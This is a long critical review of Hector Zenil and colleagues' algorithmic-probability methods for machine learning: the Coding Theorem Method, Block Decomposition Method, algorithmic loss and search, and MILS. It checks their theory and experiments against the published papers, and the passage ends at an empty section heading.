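# Hector Zenil's machine learning guided by algorithmic probability

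## Algorithmic complexity and how Zenil estimates it

Hector Zenil is a computer scientist. According to King's College London's page *Dr Hector Zenil*, he is a Senior Lecturer and Associate Professor there and earlier led the Algorithmic Dynamics Lab at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. He and various co-authors propose training machine-learning models by searching for the simplest program that explains the data, and measuring a model's errors by program length. Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues (2021) describe the method in full in *Algorithmic Probability-Guided Machine Learning on Non-Differentiable Spaces*.

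Standard training works differently. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a loss function turns the gap between the model's prediction and the true answer into a single number, for instance the squared difference. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

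new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the loss at old θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for a small step size. The procedure uses only the slope of the loss to decide how to change the parameters, so the loss has to be smooth. Where the loss jumps, the slope at one point doesn't predict the value a short distance away, and where it is flat between jumps, the slope is zero and the parameters don't change. Program length isn't smooth, because it comes in whole bits, and changing one digit of a very regular string can add several bits to the shortest program. Zenil's group therefore needs a new loss and a new way to minimize it, and both depend on some way of measuring program length.

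### Program length and its limits

The algorithmic complexity K(x) of a string x, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than to contain the string and print it. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If y is x with every bit flipped, K(x|y) is tiny however complex x may be. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues build their loss from this conditional quantity, with the true answer as x and the model's prediction as y.

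The complexity of a string depends on the computer or programming language used to define it. The invariance theorem limits this dependence for optimal computers, which can run any other computer's programs if a translator of fixed length is added before them. For any two optimal computers U and V, there is a constant c, the length of the longer translator, such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x. However, c can be arbitrarily large. A few hundred bits are negligible for a string of a million bits, but they can make up almost the entire value of K for a string of twelve bits.

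Algorithmic probability approaches the same matter from the side of chance. Suppose that coin tosses supply the bits of a program. A given program p then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and the chance of getting x as output is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x

No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total over all strings at or below 1. A program of 10 bits contributes about a thousandth and one of 20 bits about a millionth, so short programs account for most of the sum. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues print the summand as 1/|p|, which is a misprint. By Leonid Levin's coding theorem, −log₂ m(x) and K(x) differ by less than a constant that does not depend on x. A string that random programs often output therefore also has a short program, and one can in principle estimate K(x) by counting outputs, without finding the shortest program.

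No algorithm can compute K for all strings. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short proof related to Berry's paradox about "the smallest number not nameable in under eleven words". Suppose a program could compute K. Then a slightly longer program could take any n, go through the whole numbers in order, and output the first whose complexity is at least 2n. Writing down n takes at most n bits, and the rest of the program takes a fixed number of bits, c. The output would therefore have a description of at most n + c bits, which is less than 2n when n is larger than c, contradicting its complexity of at least 2n.

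One can, however, approximate K from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs every program up to slightly more than the length of x for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. As t grows, this length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). In general, nobody can tell when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt with x as its output. This is the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. No matching procedure approximates K from below. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues mistakenly call the existing estimates of K "lower bounds".

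### The Coding Theorem Method

For decades researchers used file compressors to estimate K. The length of a compressed file plus that of its decompressor is an upper bound on K. But common compressors mostly exploit repetition, so they come close to measuring Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability computed from how often each symbol or block occurs. They are nearly useless on very short strings. Zenil's alternative, the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), estimates K by applying the coding theorem. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) gives the details.

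A Turing machine is a minimal computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. The table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next for each combination of internal state and symbol under the head. With n states and the symbols 0 and 1, the table has 2n entries. Each entry can be one of 4n instructions that continue the computation (two symbols, two directions, n states) or one of two that halt it (write 0 or write 1), so there are (4n+2)^(2n) possible machines. There are 7,529,536 machines with three states, about 11 billion with four, and 26,559,922,791,424 with five.

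The computer starts every machine on a blank tape and lets it run. If the machine halts, the stretch of tape that its head has visited is its output. For machines of up to four states mathematicians know exactly how long to wait: a four-state machine that has not halted after 107 steps never will. For five states no such limit had been proved at the time, and Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped at 500 steps. By leaving out mirror images and machines with trivially predictable behavior they cut the enumeration to 4/11 of its size, and the run took 18 days on 25 processors. The last step is arithmetic. Let D(x) be the number of machines that output x, divided by the number that halt. Then

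CTM(x) = −log₂ D(x)

*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) gives the whole output distribution for three-state machines. The string "0" makes up a quarter of all outputs, so it scores 2 bits. "0000" has a frequency of 0.000968 and scores 10.0 bits, while "0011" has a frequency of 0.000321 and scores 11.6. The order is intuitive, but scores of 10.0 and 11.6 bits are less so for strings only four bits long.

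The five-state run produced 99,608 different strings: every string of up to 11 bits, all but two of the 12-bit strings, and about half of those with 13 to 15 bits. A version whose machines move on a grid covers square blocks of up to 4 by 4 cells. The complete tables stop at these sizes because each additional state enormously increases the computation needed but makes the strings only a little longer.

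The 500-step limit missed at most about two in a hundred million of the halting machines. In a sample of about 12 billion machines allowed to run for 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500. Soler-Toscano and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve to the halting times and estimated the missed share at 6 × 10^(−173). That estimate cannot be right, because it implies they should not have found even one of the 50. The actual loss is very small, but the rarest strings in the table have frequencies near one in a billion. The table is therefore less reliable for complex strings than for simple ones.

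### Cutting larger objects into blocks

Hardly any data set consists of 12-bit strings. For anything larger the group uses the Block Decomposition Method (BDM), which Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, describe at length. One cuts the object X into blocks small enough for the CTM table. If the different blocks are r₁, r₂ and so on, and block rᵢ occurs nᵢ times, then

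BDM(X) = Σ [ CTM(rᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ ]

A program for X could consist of a short program for each different block, plus the number of times n to repeat that block, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down.

Repeating "01" nine times gives an 18-bit string. Zenil and colleagues cut it into 12-bit blocks that overlap by 11 bits. This gives seven blocks, four of them 010101010101 and three 101010101010, and CTM assigns 26.99 bits to each pattern. One could equally cut the string into pairs of bits, each with a CTM value of 3.33.

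| Block length | Overlap | Blocks found | Sum | BDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 4 and 3 of two kinds | 26.99 + log₂ 4 + 26.99 + log₂ 3 | 57.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 of "01", 8 of "10" | 3.33 + log₂ 9 + 3.33 + log₂ 8 | 12.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 of "01" | 3.33 + log₂ 9 | 6.50 |

The string is the same in every row, yet the highest score is almost nine times the lowest. A BDM value is therefore meaningful only for a given way of cutting the string, and comparing values from different cuts is a mistake. Comparing strings cut the same way makes more sense. With the same sliding window of 12, an irregular 18-bit string would yield seven different blocks of around 33 bits each, for a total near 230, compared with 57.57 for the repeated "01".

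A string's BDM value can be much larger than its length. In one experiment, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues encode two unknown parameters as the 16-bit string 0101000000010000. They give its BDM value as 153.719 and the expected value for strings of that kind as about 162.658. Yet a string's complexity cannot exceed its length by more than a small constant, because a program can contain the string itself. The figures fit a 12-bit window that slides over the 16 bits, producing five blocks at an average of 32.5 bits each. The total is inflated partly because the overlapping windows count most of the bits several times. CTM values are also well above the length of the strings, since a table of Turing-machine rules is an inefficient way to write twelve digits, and picking out one five-state machine among all of them takes about 44.6 bits. The value 153.719 is therefore a score, not the length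 of a program for the string, and it is informative because it is lower than 162.658. Even the nine-bit gap is hard to interpret, because the overlap inflates differences as well as totals.

For their loss function the group needs K(x|y), and they offer two conditional versions of BDM. The coarse version ignores the blocks that X and Y have in common:

coarse BDM(X|Y) = Σ [ CTM(r) + log₂ n ] over blocks found only in X, plus log₂ n for each shared block whose count in X differs from its count in Y

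where n is the count in X. With blocks of two and no overlap, "01" repeated nine times scores 0 given itself and log₂ 9 = 3.17 given "01" repeated four times. Given "10" repeated nine times, it scores the full 6.50, as if Y were of no help at all, although a program that flips every bit would do the job. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues name this blindness to relations between different blocks as one of the main weaknesses of the coarse version.

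Their strong version repairs it by pairing each block of X with some block of Y:

strong BDM(X|Y) = the minimum, over all pairings P, of Σ [ CTM(block of X | its partner in Y) + f ] + |P|

Here f is the earlier correction for unequal counts, and |P| is the length of the program that computes the pairing. The conditional CTM inside the sum is −log₂ of the share of entries in a table of inputs and outputs in which y leads to x. As printed, the table is a set in which each pair occurs only once, so all pairs in it would get the same value. The definition is useful only if the table counts repeats, that is, the different programs that turn y into x. The authors acknowledge that no sufficiently complete table of this kind yet existed for Turing machines. They instead used tables for particular domains, such as cellular automata, and do not guarantee that the estimates from those tables are consistent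 or unbiased.

BDM has a different limitation on large objects, where it is in effect another statistic of block frequencies. There are only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks, so once an object contains them all, the CTM values in the formula add up to a fixed sum and only the counts can still change. The sum of the logarithms of the counts is largest when all blocks are equally common, which is also when entropy is largest. Zenil and colleagues prove that BDM and block entropy differ by at most a multiple of the logarithm of the number of blocks, and they describe entropy as the worst case of their method. This result is weaker than it may seem, because with a fixed block size neither quantity can grow faster than that logarithm anyway.

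It also follows that BDM can fall far below K. A random string of a million 12-bit blocks has a complexity of about 12 million bits, but BDM adds 4,096 CTM values and 4,096 logarithms, each about 8, for a total of roughly 165,000. When the blocks don't overlap, BDM ignores their order, so every reshuffling of the same blocks gets the same score. Zenil and colleagues include a term for the number of possible arrangements in their bound on K, but not in the BDM value. For a large object, such as the weights of a neural network, BDM therefore measures mostly block statistics unless the object is very repetitive or the table of blocks grows.

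### The dispute with Vitányi

Paul Vitányi, of the Dutch research center CWI, co-wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. In a 2020 survey in the journal *Entropy*, he singles out CTM as popular and problematic. He grants that K, though incomputable in general, may well be computable for some short strings. His main complaint is about the constant in the coding theorem. The proof relies on a machine that decodes a complicated code, and the description of that machine goes into the constant, which Vitányi puts at much more than 100 bits. The experiments concern strings whose complexity is perhaps below 20 bits. If each estimate may be off by 100 bits, the theorem does not guarantee that the string with the lower score is simpler. He concludes that the approach is "only suggestive and can not be proved correct".

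Vitányi adds that the invariance theorem requires the reference computer to be optimal, not just universal. A computer that accepts only programs written twice in a row is universal, but it doubles every complexity, so the theorem fails for it. Nobody has shown that CTM's collection of small machines can substitute for an optimal machine. He also objects that in a related paper the probabilities add up to infinity, because machine number i receives a weight proportional to 1/i. This objection to the formula he cites is fair, but it does not apply to CTM as described above, which divides by the number of halting machines so that the frequencies add up to 1.

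Zenil's reply, the review that contains the three-state table, appeared in the same journal eight weeks later. In it, Zenil says that CTM and BDM do not prove that K is computable, that the reference machine is optimal, that the constant is under control, or that the rankings are robust. This concedes most of what Vitányi had argued. (On its online calculator, which the review quotes, the group goes further and describes the constant as "apparently" under control.) Zenil counters that compressors also have an unknown constant and that they detect only repetition. A compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π or in 123456789101112…, although very short programs can generate both. Vitányi had defended compressors on the assumption that natural data contain no such constructs, but Zenil sees them as the cases the theory exists to handle. Neither paper settles the empirical question of how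 often real data have regularities of this sort.

Without a proof, the case for CTM rests on whether different families of small machines agree. Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared the four-state and five-state tables on the 1,832 strings that both contain and found a rank correlation of 0.93. Some of this agreement is built in, because in about a fifth of the five-state machines (exactly (18/22)^8), the first four states never lead to the fifth, so the machine runs just like a four-state one. Soler-Toscano and colleagues nonetheless call the four-state machines a negligible part of the larger set. Other kinds of computer provide better evidence. Zenil reports that Turing machines, cellular automata (rows of cells that a fixed rule updates) and Post tag systems (which rewrite strings) rank short strings in much the same order. The theory gave no reason to expect this, and the mathematician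 Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the field, took it as a sign that the choice of machine matters less in practice than people had feared. The agreement is closest for the most frequent strings and weaker for the rare ones, so CTM is more reliable for picking out simple strings than for ranking complex ones.

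## A loss function and search that do without gradients

### Error as missing information

Most training measures error as a distance between numbers. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues instead ask how much information one would still need to get from the model's prediction to the truth. If y is the true answer and ŷ the prediction, their algorithmic loss is the conditional complexity

L(y, ŷ) = K(y|ŷ)

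A perfect prediction leaves only a few bits, for the instruction to copy ŷ, whereas a prediction unrelated to the answer saves nothing. For the cost of a model M over a training set of inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, they add up the squared losses:

J(M) = Σ K(yᵢ | M(xᵢ))²

They justify the loss by comparing M with an ideal model M*, the shortest program that turns every xᵢ into its yᵢ. If a computable process produced the data, algorithmic probability makes M* the best guess at that process. Now take any imperfect model M. For each prediction ŷᵢ there is a correction program, K(yᵢ|ŷᵢ) bits long, that turns it into the right answer. M together with its corrections gets every answer right, so it cannot be shorter than M*:

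K(M*) ≤ K(M) + Σ K(yᵢ|ŷᵢ) + a constant

Lowering the right-hand side therefore brings it closer to the length of the ideal model. (The proof omits the bits needed to match each correction to its input.) Both terms matter because a model that memorizes all the answers needs no corrections but is long, while one that always outputs zero is short but needs long corrections. Statisticians call this trade-off the minimum description length principle.

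This argument supports a plain sum of losses, not a sum of squares. Suppose model A needs 6 bits of correction on each of two examples, while model B needs none on the first and 10 on the second. B has the lower plain sum, 10 against 12, but A has the lower sum of squares, 72 against 100. In ordinary statistics, squared error is justified when errors follow a normal distribution, because it then equals the negative logarithm of the data's probability, up to constants. By the coding theorem, K is already a logarithm of this kind, so squaring it has no such meaning. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues say only that squares match the most widely used cost functions. They conjecture that any way of adding up the losses that weights them "correctly and uniformly" will be equivalent, which is false if squaring counts as one. The objection applies only to their examples of parameter fitting, since they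 don't square the losses for classification.

### Classes without labels

Classification needs a different output, because an ordinary class label contains almost no information about the class. A neural network that sorts images into ten classes typically outputs ten probabilities, and the class with the highest probability gives the label, say 7. The number is arbitrary, since renumbering the classes would change nothing about the images. K(7|3) is a few bits whatever classes 7 and 3 contain, so with labels as outputs the algorithmic loss could not distinguish a small error from a large one.

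Hernández-Orozco and colleagues have the model output an object that has something in common with the members of the class. For each class j, training picks the object cⱼ* that minimizes Σ K(xᵢ|cⱼ*) over the training examples of that class. A new object x is assigned to the class with the smallest K(x|cⱼ*). The loss measures how much of the input remains unexplained once the class is known, whereas in regression it measures how much of the answer is missing. The procedure is a version of nearest-centroid classification, which assigns a point to the class whose average is closest, but it uses program length instead of distance.

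Suppose one class contains square numbers and the other contains primes, and each class's representative is the rule that generates it. The number 1,522,756 takes 21 bits to write down. Given the rule for squares, we need only specify its square root, 1,234, which takes 11 bits. The rule for primes does not shorten the description, so the number is classified as a square. An ideal representative would contain everything the members of its class share, so that describing a member would require only what is peculiar to it.

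Hernández-Orozco and colleagues state a theorem that any classifier with the lowest possible loss is ideal in this sense. The proof has a gap, because it improves a supposedly non-ideal classifier by having it output a separate program for one object, and that program need not be the representative of any class. A classifier allowed to do this could output each object itself and reduce the loss to almost nothing without classifying anything. The theorem therefore guarantees little about a classifier limited to one representative per class.

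The estimate of K(x|c*) is also flawed. Even with a table that counts repeats, the printed formula for conditional CTM divides by the number of all input-output pairs. It should divide by the number of pairs with the given input, because the estimate takes the input as known. For example, a table of 128 rules, each applied to 4,096 inputs, has 524,288 entries. The formula assigns 19 bits to a pair that occurs once, although anyone who knows the input needs only 7 bits to name the rule. If every input occurs equally often, the mistake adds the same 12 bits to every estimate, so the closest representative stays the closest, but a sum of squares would be distorted. Two later versions of the formula also omit the minus sign, which would make the estimates negative.

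### Why gradient descent fails on this cost

To show what the new cost does to gradient descent, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use a regression with two unknowns. They generate 20 random data points from

f(a, b) = 0.101010… × a + 0.010101… × b

where the coefficients are in binary and equal 2/3 and 1/3. The model is M(a, b) = s₁a + s₂b, and the task is to recover s₁ and s₂.

With squared numerical error, the cost is a smooth bowl whose lowest point lies at the true values. The algorithmic cost, estimated with coarse conditional BDM and blocks of three digits, gives a jagged surface with many local minima. For example, 255 is 011111111 in nine binary digits and 256 is 100000000. When they are split into blocks of three, they have no block in common, so coarse BDM treats them as unrelated even though they are consecutive. As s₁ changes slightly, the predictions cross many boundaries of this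 kind and the cost jumps up and down, so gradient descent has no usable slope to follow.

They compared several ways of minimizing this loss. They gave gradient descent an advantage by confining it to a square around the solution that extended 0.25 in each direction. The best result still came from drawing 5,000 points at random and keeping the one with the lowest loss. They acknowledge that random sampling would not scale to larger problems.

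The comparison shows only that gradient descent fails on the algorithmic cost. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues say that ordinary calculus solves this example perfectly and efficiently with the mean squared error. Two of the 20 points are enough to solve it, since they give two linear equations in two unknowns. The example can illustrate a search method for jagged costs, but it gives no reason to prefer a jagged cost to a smooth one.

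### Searching from simple to complex

Their replacement for gradient descent is algorithmic search, which they call "algorithmic parameter optimization". It has four steps:

1. List all possible parameter settings by estimated complexity, simplest first.
2. Put the next setting into the model and compute the cost on the training data.
3. If the cost is the lowest so far, keep the setting.
4. Stop once the cost is low enough or after a fixed number of tries. Otherwise return to step 2.

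The list is finite because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. Ranking the settings takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once, and the list can be reused for other problems. The search also works with any cost function, including mean squared error.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues claim that the search naturally tends to avoid overfitting, where a model matches noise and other accidents of the training data and then predicts new data badly. Whether it does depends on when the search stops. If it stops at the first setting whose loss falls below some threshold, it returns the simplest setting that fits that well and never tries the more complex ones that might fit the noise. If it runs through the whole list, it returns the setting with the lowest training loss, as any exhaustive search would, and the order of the list matters only for breaking ties.

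Someone therefore has to choose the threshold. Zero is usually too strict, because in the regression even the best 8-bit parameters only approximate the outputs. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues say that no general method can find the right value, since K is not computable, and suggest rules of thumb such as checking the model's accuracy on held-out data. This check is also a common way to decide when to stop training a neural network. Stopping the search early limits overfitting under any order fixed in advance, because a short list of candidates has few chances to match noise by accident. Trying simple settings first helps only if good settings tend to be simple, and the authors expect the search to do poorly when the right model is complex.

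### How much the order gains

At 8 bits each, the two true parameters round to 0.10101011 and 0.01010101. This pair has a BDM score of 44.26, and the mean for all pairs is 47.67. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of candidates, so the 3.4-bit gap should make the pair about 2^3.4, or 11, times faster to find. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give this speedup as a minimum. In the actual list, the pair is 1,026th of 65,281, which they describe as nearly 65 times faster.

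The ratio of those two numbers is 64, which is the gain over a random search that may try the same pair more than once. A random search without repeats needs only half the list on average, or about 32,600 tries, so the gain over it is about 32 times, still three times what the BDM gap predicted. Both comparisons assume that the solution can be identified when the search reaches it. Without a suitable threshold for doing so, either search would have to go through the whole list, and ordering the list would save no tries.

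The gain depends entirely on the target. Suppose all 65,281 pairs are equally likely to be the right one. In any list without repeats, each pair occupies exactly one place, so the average place of the target is

(1 + 2 + … + 65,281) / 65,281 = 32,641

whatever the order. Every place that a simple pair gains, some other pair loses. If one searched from complex to simple instead, the pair in the example would come 64,256th. Simple-first order is faster on average only if simple targets are more common than complex ones, and in this example the researchers chose the repeating digits themselves.

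Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call the assumption of simplicity a strong one. They defend it with Ockham's razor and with research that finds a bias toward simple outputs in many systems. They also point to π and e, which look random but have short programs. At 32 bits of precision, they give BDM scores of 666.155 for π and 674.258 for e, against about 681.2 for a random string, and conclude that the search would find the two constants about 2^8 and 2^7 times faster. The speedup for e matches the 7-bit gap between its score and the random string's. The gap for π is 15 bits, which would give a speedup of 2^15, so one of the numbers for π must be wrong.

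The example is also doubtful because, in most programming languages, a program that computes π is longer than 32 bits, so a short program for π does not make its first 32 bits simple. BDM uses only short blocks, so it could not detect such a program anyway. The complexity of a measured constant can also depend on its units. A length of 2/3 of a meter has repeating digits, but the same length in feet is 2.187…, which has no obvious pattern. Converting units adds a fixed number of bits to a program, but for an 8-bit parameter that addition may exceed the whole complexity of the number.

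Algorithmic search is also a brute-force method, although Hernández-Orozco and colleagues say that it meets its aims "in an efficient amount of time". The loss at one setting does not affect which setting the search tries next. Gradient descent uses the result of each step to choose the next, and evolutionary methods modify the best candidates found so far. They cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which drawing mutations by algorithmic probability reduced an exponential search to a quadratic one, but their new search has no comparable feedback. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues admit that it may be slower than random search on a large class of problems.

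The lack of feedback matters more as models grow. Ten 8-bit parameters have 2^80, or about 10^24, possible settings, and even a thousandfold reduction leaves 10^21. The strongest argument for the method is that fewer than 2^(k+1) settings can have a complexity of k bits or less, however many parameters the model has. If the right setting is simple enough, a search in true order of complexity would find it early, even in a huge space. But the search would have to generate settings in that order without first listing them all, and estimate complexity reliably for long strings. For larger problems, the group instead searches one block of bits at a time and fixes it before moving to the next. This makes the search feasible but can miss the best combination.

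### Deleting what changes complexity least

Zenil's group has another method without gradients, which simplifies data instead of fitting a model to answers. Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Algorithmic Information Loss Methods for Dimension Reduction*, describe it mainly for networks. The journal *Information Sciences* published the work under the same title in December 2025, as Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2025). The method, called Minimal Information Loss Selection or MILS, takes a network G and a desired number of links. For each link e, it estimates the complexity C of the network with and without that link:

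I(G, e) = C(G) − C(G without e)

The algorithm deletes the link whose removal changes the complexity least, recalculates the differences for the smaller network, and repeats until few enough links remain. It deletes tied links all at once, so it can end up with fewer links than requested. The printed pseudocode picks the smallest value of I, not the value closest to zero. Taken literally, it would delete the link whose removal raises complexity most, contrary to the stated aim.

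In MILS, unlike in algorithmic search, each result determines the next step. Checking every possible set of links would take exponential time, whereas the step-by-step version takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of links, multiplied by the time needed to estimate complexity. However, deletions that are harmless individually may not form the best set. Zenil and colleagues prove that the resulting error grows at most in proportion to the number of deletions times a logarithm of the network's size. This bound applies to exact complexity, not to BDM.

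In practice the estimates can depend on how one numbers the nodes. One of their illustrations is a network of four nodes with all twelve possible directed links. Any two links are interchangeable, yet the method treats ten as equally dispensable and the last two in the table of links as different. With BDM, deleting a link changes one cell of that table, and if the blocks do not overlap, only one block changes. The ranking then depends as much on which small patterns are common in the table as on the structure of the network.

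Zenil and colleagues compared MILS with random deletion and two established methods. Transitive reduction removes as many links as it can while preserving which nodes can reach which others. Spectral sparsification preserves the spectrum of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes connect. On real biological, social and electrical networks, MILS was significantly better than both at preserving the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbors of a node are also linked. On random networks, MILS had no significant advantage.

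The result on real networks is less impressive given the methods chosen for comparison. If A leads to B and B leads to C, transitive reduction deletes a direct link from A to C as redundant, but that link completes a triangle. Spectral sparsification also tends to thin out dense clusters, because their links have many substitutes. Both methods therefore tend to remove the links that the clustering coefficient counts, so a method designed to preserve clustering would have been a harder test.

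## What the experiments without gradients found

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues tested algorithmic search on an equation with two unknown parameters, and the algorithmic classifier on several sets of small images and bit strings. Short programs generated all the data, which suits a method that searches for short programs. In most comparisons with neural networks, the result depends heavily on how much information about the generating program each method had before training.

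### Two parameters of a differential equation

The equations describe two quantities that change over time:

dz₁/dt = −θ₁z₁

dz₂/dt = −θ₁z₁ − θ₂z₂

At the start, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0. The task is to recover θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = 1 from the values of z₁ and z₂ at ten moments. Each parameter has four bits for the whole part and four for the fraction, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 candidate pairs. The right pair comes 5,093rd in order of BDM score. A random search without repeats would need about 32,800 tries on average, so the ordering makes the search about six times faster. The pair's BDM score is nine bits below the average, which should have made the search about 500 times faster by the rule used in the regression example.

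The pair scores low because 5 and 1 are whole numbers, so all eight fraction bits are zero. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues took the example and its values from an earlier study, but textbook examples tend to have round numbers, unlike measured constants. Only 256 of the candidates are pairs of whole numbers, so a search that tried those first would find the answer at least 20 times sooner than a search in BDM order.

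Two of the ten samples were enough to identify the parameters. Since z₁(t) = e^(−θ₁t), one exact value of z₁ gives θ₁, and z₂ at the same moment then gives θ₂. The data have 8 bits per value, so one sample contains at most 16 bits, the same number as the two unknown parameters, and rounding makes a second sample useful. Any method that checks every candidate could identify the parameters with about as few samples. Zenil's team ran no other method on these data.

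They also flipped random bits in the samples. The search still came close to the true parameters with 4 or 5 of every 16 bits flipped, using sets of 5, 7 or 10 samples. This kind of noise favors a loss that compares digits, because flipping a number's leading bit changes only one block of digits but changes the value so much that it would dominate a squared error. They did not test small shifts in value, which are the usual errors in real measurements and can change many digits at once, as in the step from 255 to 256 in binary.

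### Which rule drew the image

The remaining experiments are classification tasks. The table gives the share of test examples that each method classified correctly.

| Task | Chance | Algorithmic classifier | Best general-purpose network | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 rules drew an image | 9% | 98.1% | 40.4% | 98.8%, convolutional network built for the task |
| Which of 10 strings an image started from | 10% | 95.5% | 60.1% | 97.75%, exhaustive search |
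| Which of 10 lists of node functions a Boolean network has | 10% | 91.35% | 92.5% | 82.35%, logistic regression |
| Which of 10 wirings a Boolean network has | 10% | 72.4% | 32.75% | 20.75%, logistic regression |
| Whether each node has 1, 2 or 3 inputs | 33% | 70% | 43% | 37.66%, entropy in place of BDM |

The first task uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. A rule assigns a color to each of the eight possible neighborhoods, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Successive rows, placed one under another, form an image. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used rule 110, which can perform any computation, and ten rules chosen at random. They generated 32 by 32 images from random first rows, 275 for training and 1,375 for testing.

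The simple networks have one to four fully connected layers and score between 38.9% and 40.4%. As described, the layers are linear with no nonlinear function between them, so several layers can compute only what a single layer can. All four networks are therefore the same kind of model, which gives every pixel position a fixed weight for each rule. It cannot recognize a pattern that appears in a different place in each image. The networks fitted at least 95% of the training images but failed on most new ones.

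The algorithmic classifier represents each rule by a 16 by 16 image and compares images with coarse conditional BDM, which checks only whether both images contain a block, not where it lies. This works well because each rule makes most blocks impossible. A block of 4 by 4 cells, the largest size in the CTM table, depends on at most 10 cells of the row at its top (its own four and three more on each side). One rule can produce at most 2^10 = 1,024 of the 65,536 possible blocks, so a block that an image shares with a rule's representative image is strong evidence for that rule.

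The convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. Its design comes from Fernandes's Wolfram Community post *Cellular Automaton Neural Network Classification*. The filters span two rows and three columns, just enough to cover a neighborhood and the cell it produces. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that one convolutional layer, followed by layers that treat each position separately, can represent any cellular automaton. The network thus has the structure of the problem built in, but so does coarse BDM, which also looks for small local patterns wherever they occur.

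The fairest comparison in the experiment is with the convolutional network, and it is close to a tie. The algorithmic classifier made about 26 mistakes and the convolutional network about 17, a difference that could be chance. The classifier did much better than the simple networks mostly because they cannot look for local patterns. It is unclear whether algorithmic complexity contributed to the classifier's 98.1% accuracy. Counting shared blocks without weighting them by their CTM values would test this, but Hernández-Orozco and colleagues report no such control.

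They call the convolutional network an "ad-hoc solution" that does not generalize to other tasks. This network does fail on their next task, but convolution is more widely useful. In *Convolutional neural networks for automated cellular automaton classification*, Rollier, Daly and Baetens (2024) use it to sort automata into five classes by overall behavior, with a setup meant to extend beyond the elementary rules. *Supervised and unsupervised learning with numerical computation for the Wolfram cellular automata* (2025) also uses a convolutional network to identify rules and reports high accuracy.

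Identifying a rule from a clean image takes almost no learning. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020) points out that a random row of about n × 2^n cells contains every neighborhood of n cells, so a single step reveals the whole rule. For n = 3 that is about 24 cells, and these rows have 32. Even so, no method could score 100%. Rules 236 and 237 differ only in what happens to a white cell between two white neighbors. If the row wraps around at its ends, about 7% of random first rows contain no such cell, and both rules draw the same image from them. The best possible score is therefore about 99.4%.

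### How the search could cover each quadrant

A 16 by 16 representative has 2^256 possible settings. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues started with an all-zero image and optimized one 8 by 8 quadrant at a time, first the upper left, then the upper right, then the two lower ones, keeping each quadrant fixed once it was optimized. But one quadrant still has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, settings. A computer that checked a billion settings per second would need almost 600 years to check them all, and eleven representatives have 44 quadrants.

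They describe each step as equivalent to going through all these settings but do not explain how they did it. If the blocks are 4 by 4 and do not overlap, each block added to the representative lowers the loss almost independently of the others. One can then work out how many bits each of the 65,536 possible blocks would save over the training images, and fill the quadrant with the best four. This shortcut would take very little time and give nearly the same result as the full search. They may have used something like it, or stopped a longer search early.

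Either way, the result is not evidence for searching from simple to complex. They say this order should bring no significant speedup here, because they chose the rules and first rows at random.

### Flipping single pixels

To test robustness, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues flipped each of the 1,024 pixels of every test image, one at a time, and counted how often the answer changed. For the convolutional network, 13.56% of the pixels changed it, or about 139 per image. For the algorithmic classifier the figure was 1%, or 11 per image. (Their totals, 190,850 and 15,125, are exactly 138.8 and 11 times the number of images, so they look like products of rounded averages and not counts.)

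They attribute the difference to the small amount of information in one pixel. An image belongs to a class because it is algorithmically close to the class's representative, and flipping one pixel is unlikely to move it far. If the blocks don't overlap, a flip changes only one of an image's 64 blocks, and the others still count toward the right rule.

In the convolutional network, a flipped pixel appears in up to six filter positions, where it can create patterns that the true rule never produces. In a clean image, a single pattern that a rule can't produce is conclusive evidence against that rule, so training on clean images rewards a network for giving such patterns great weight. Adding images with flipped pixels to the training set would probably make the network more tolerant of them. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues claim only that their classifier is robust without special measures,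 not that networks can't be made more robust. The advantage they measured is large, but it is over a single network that was not trained to ignore noise. They also describe this network as designed "without a specific purpose in mind", although they had introduced it as specialized for the task.

### Which string an image started from

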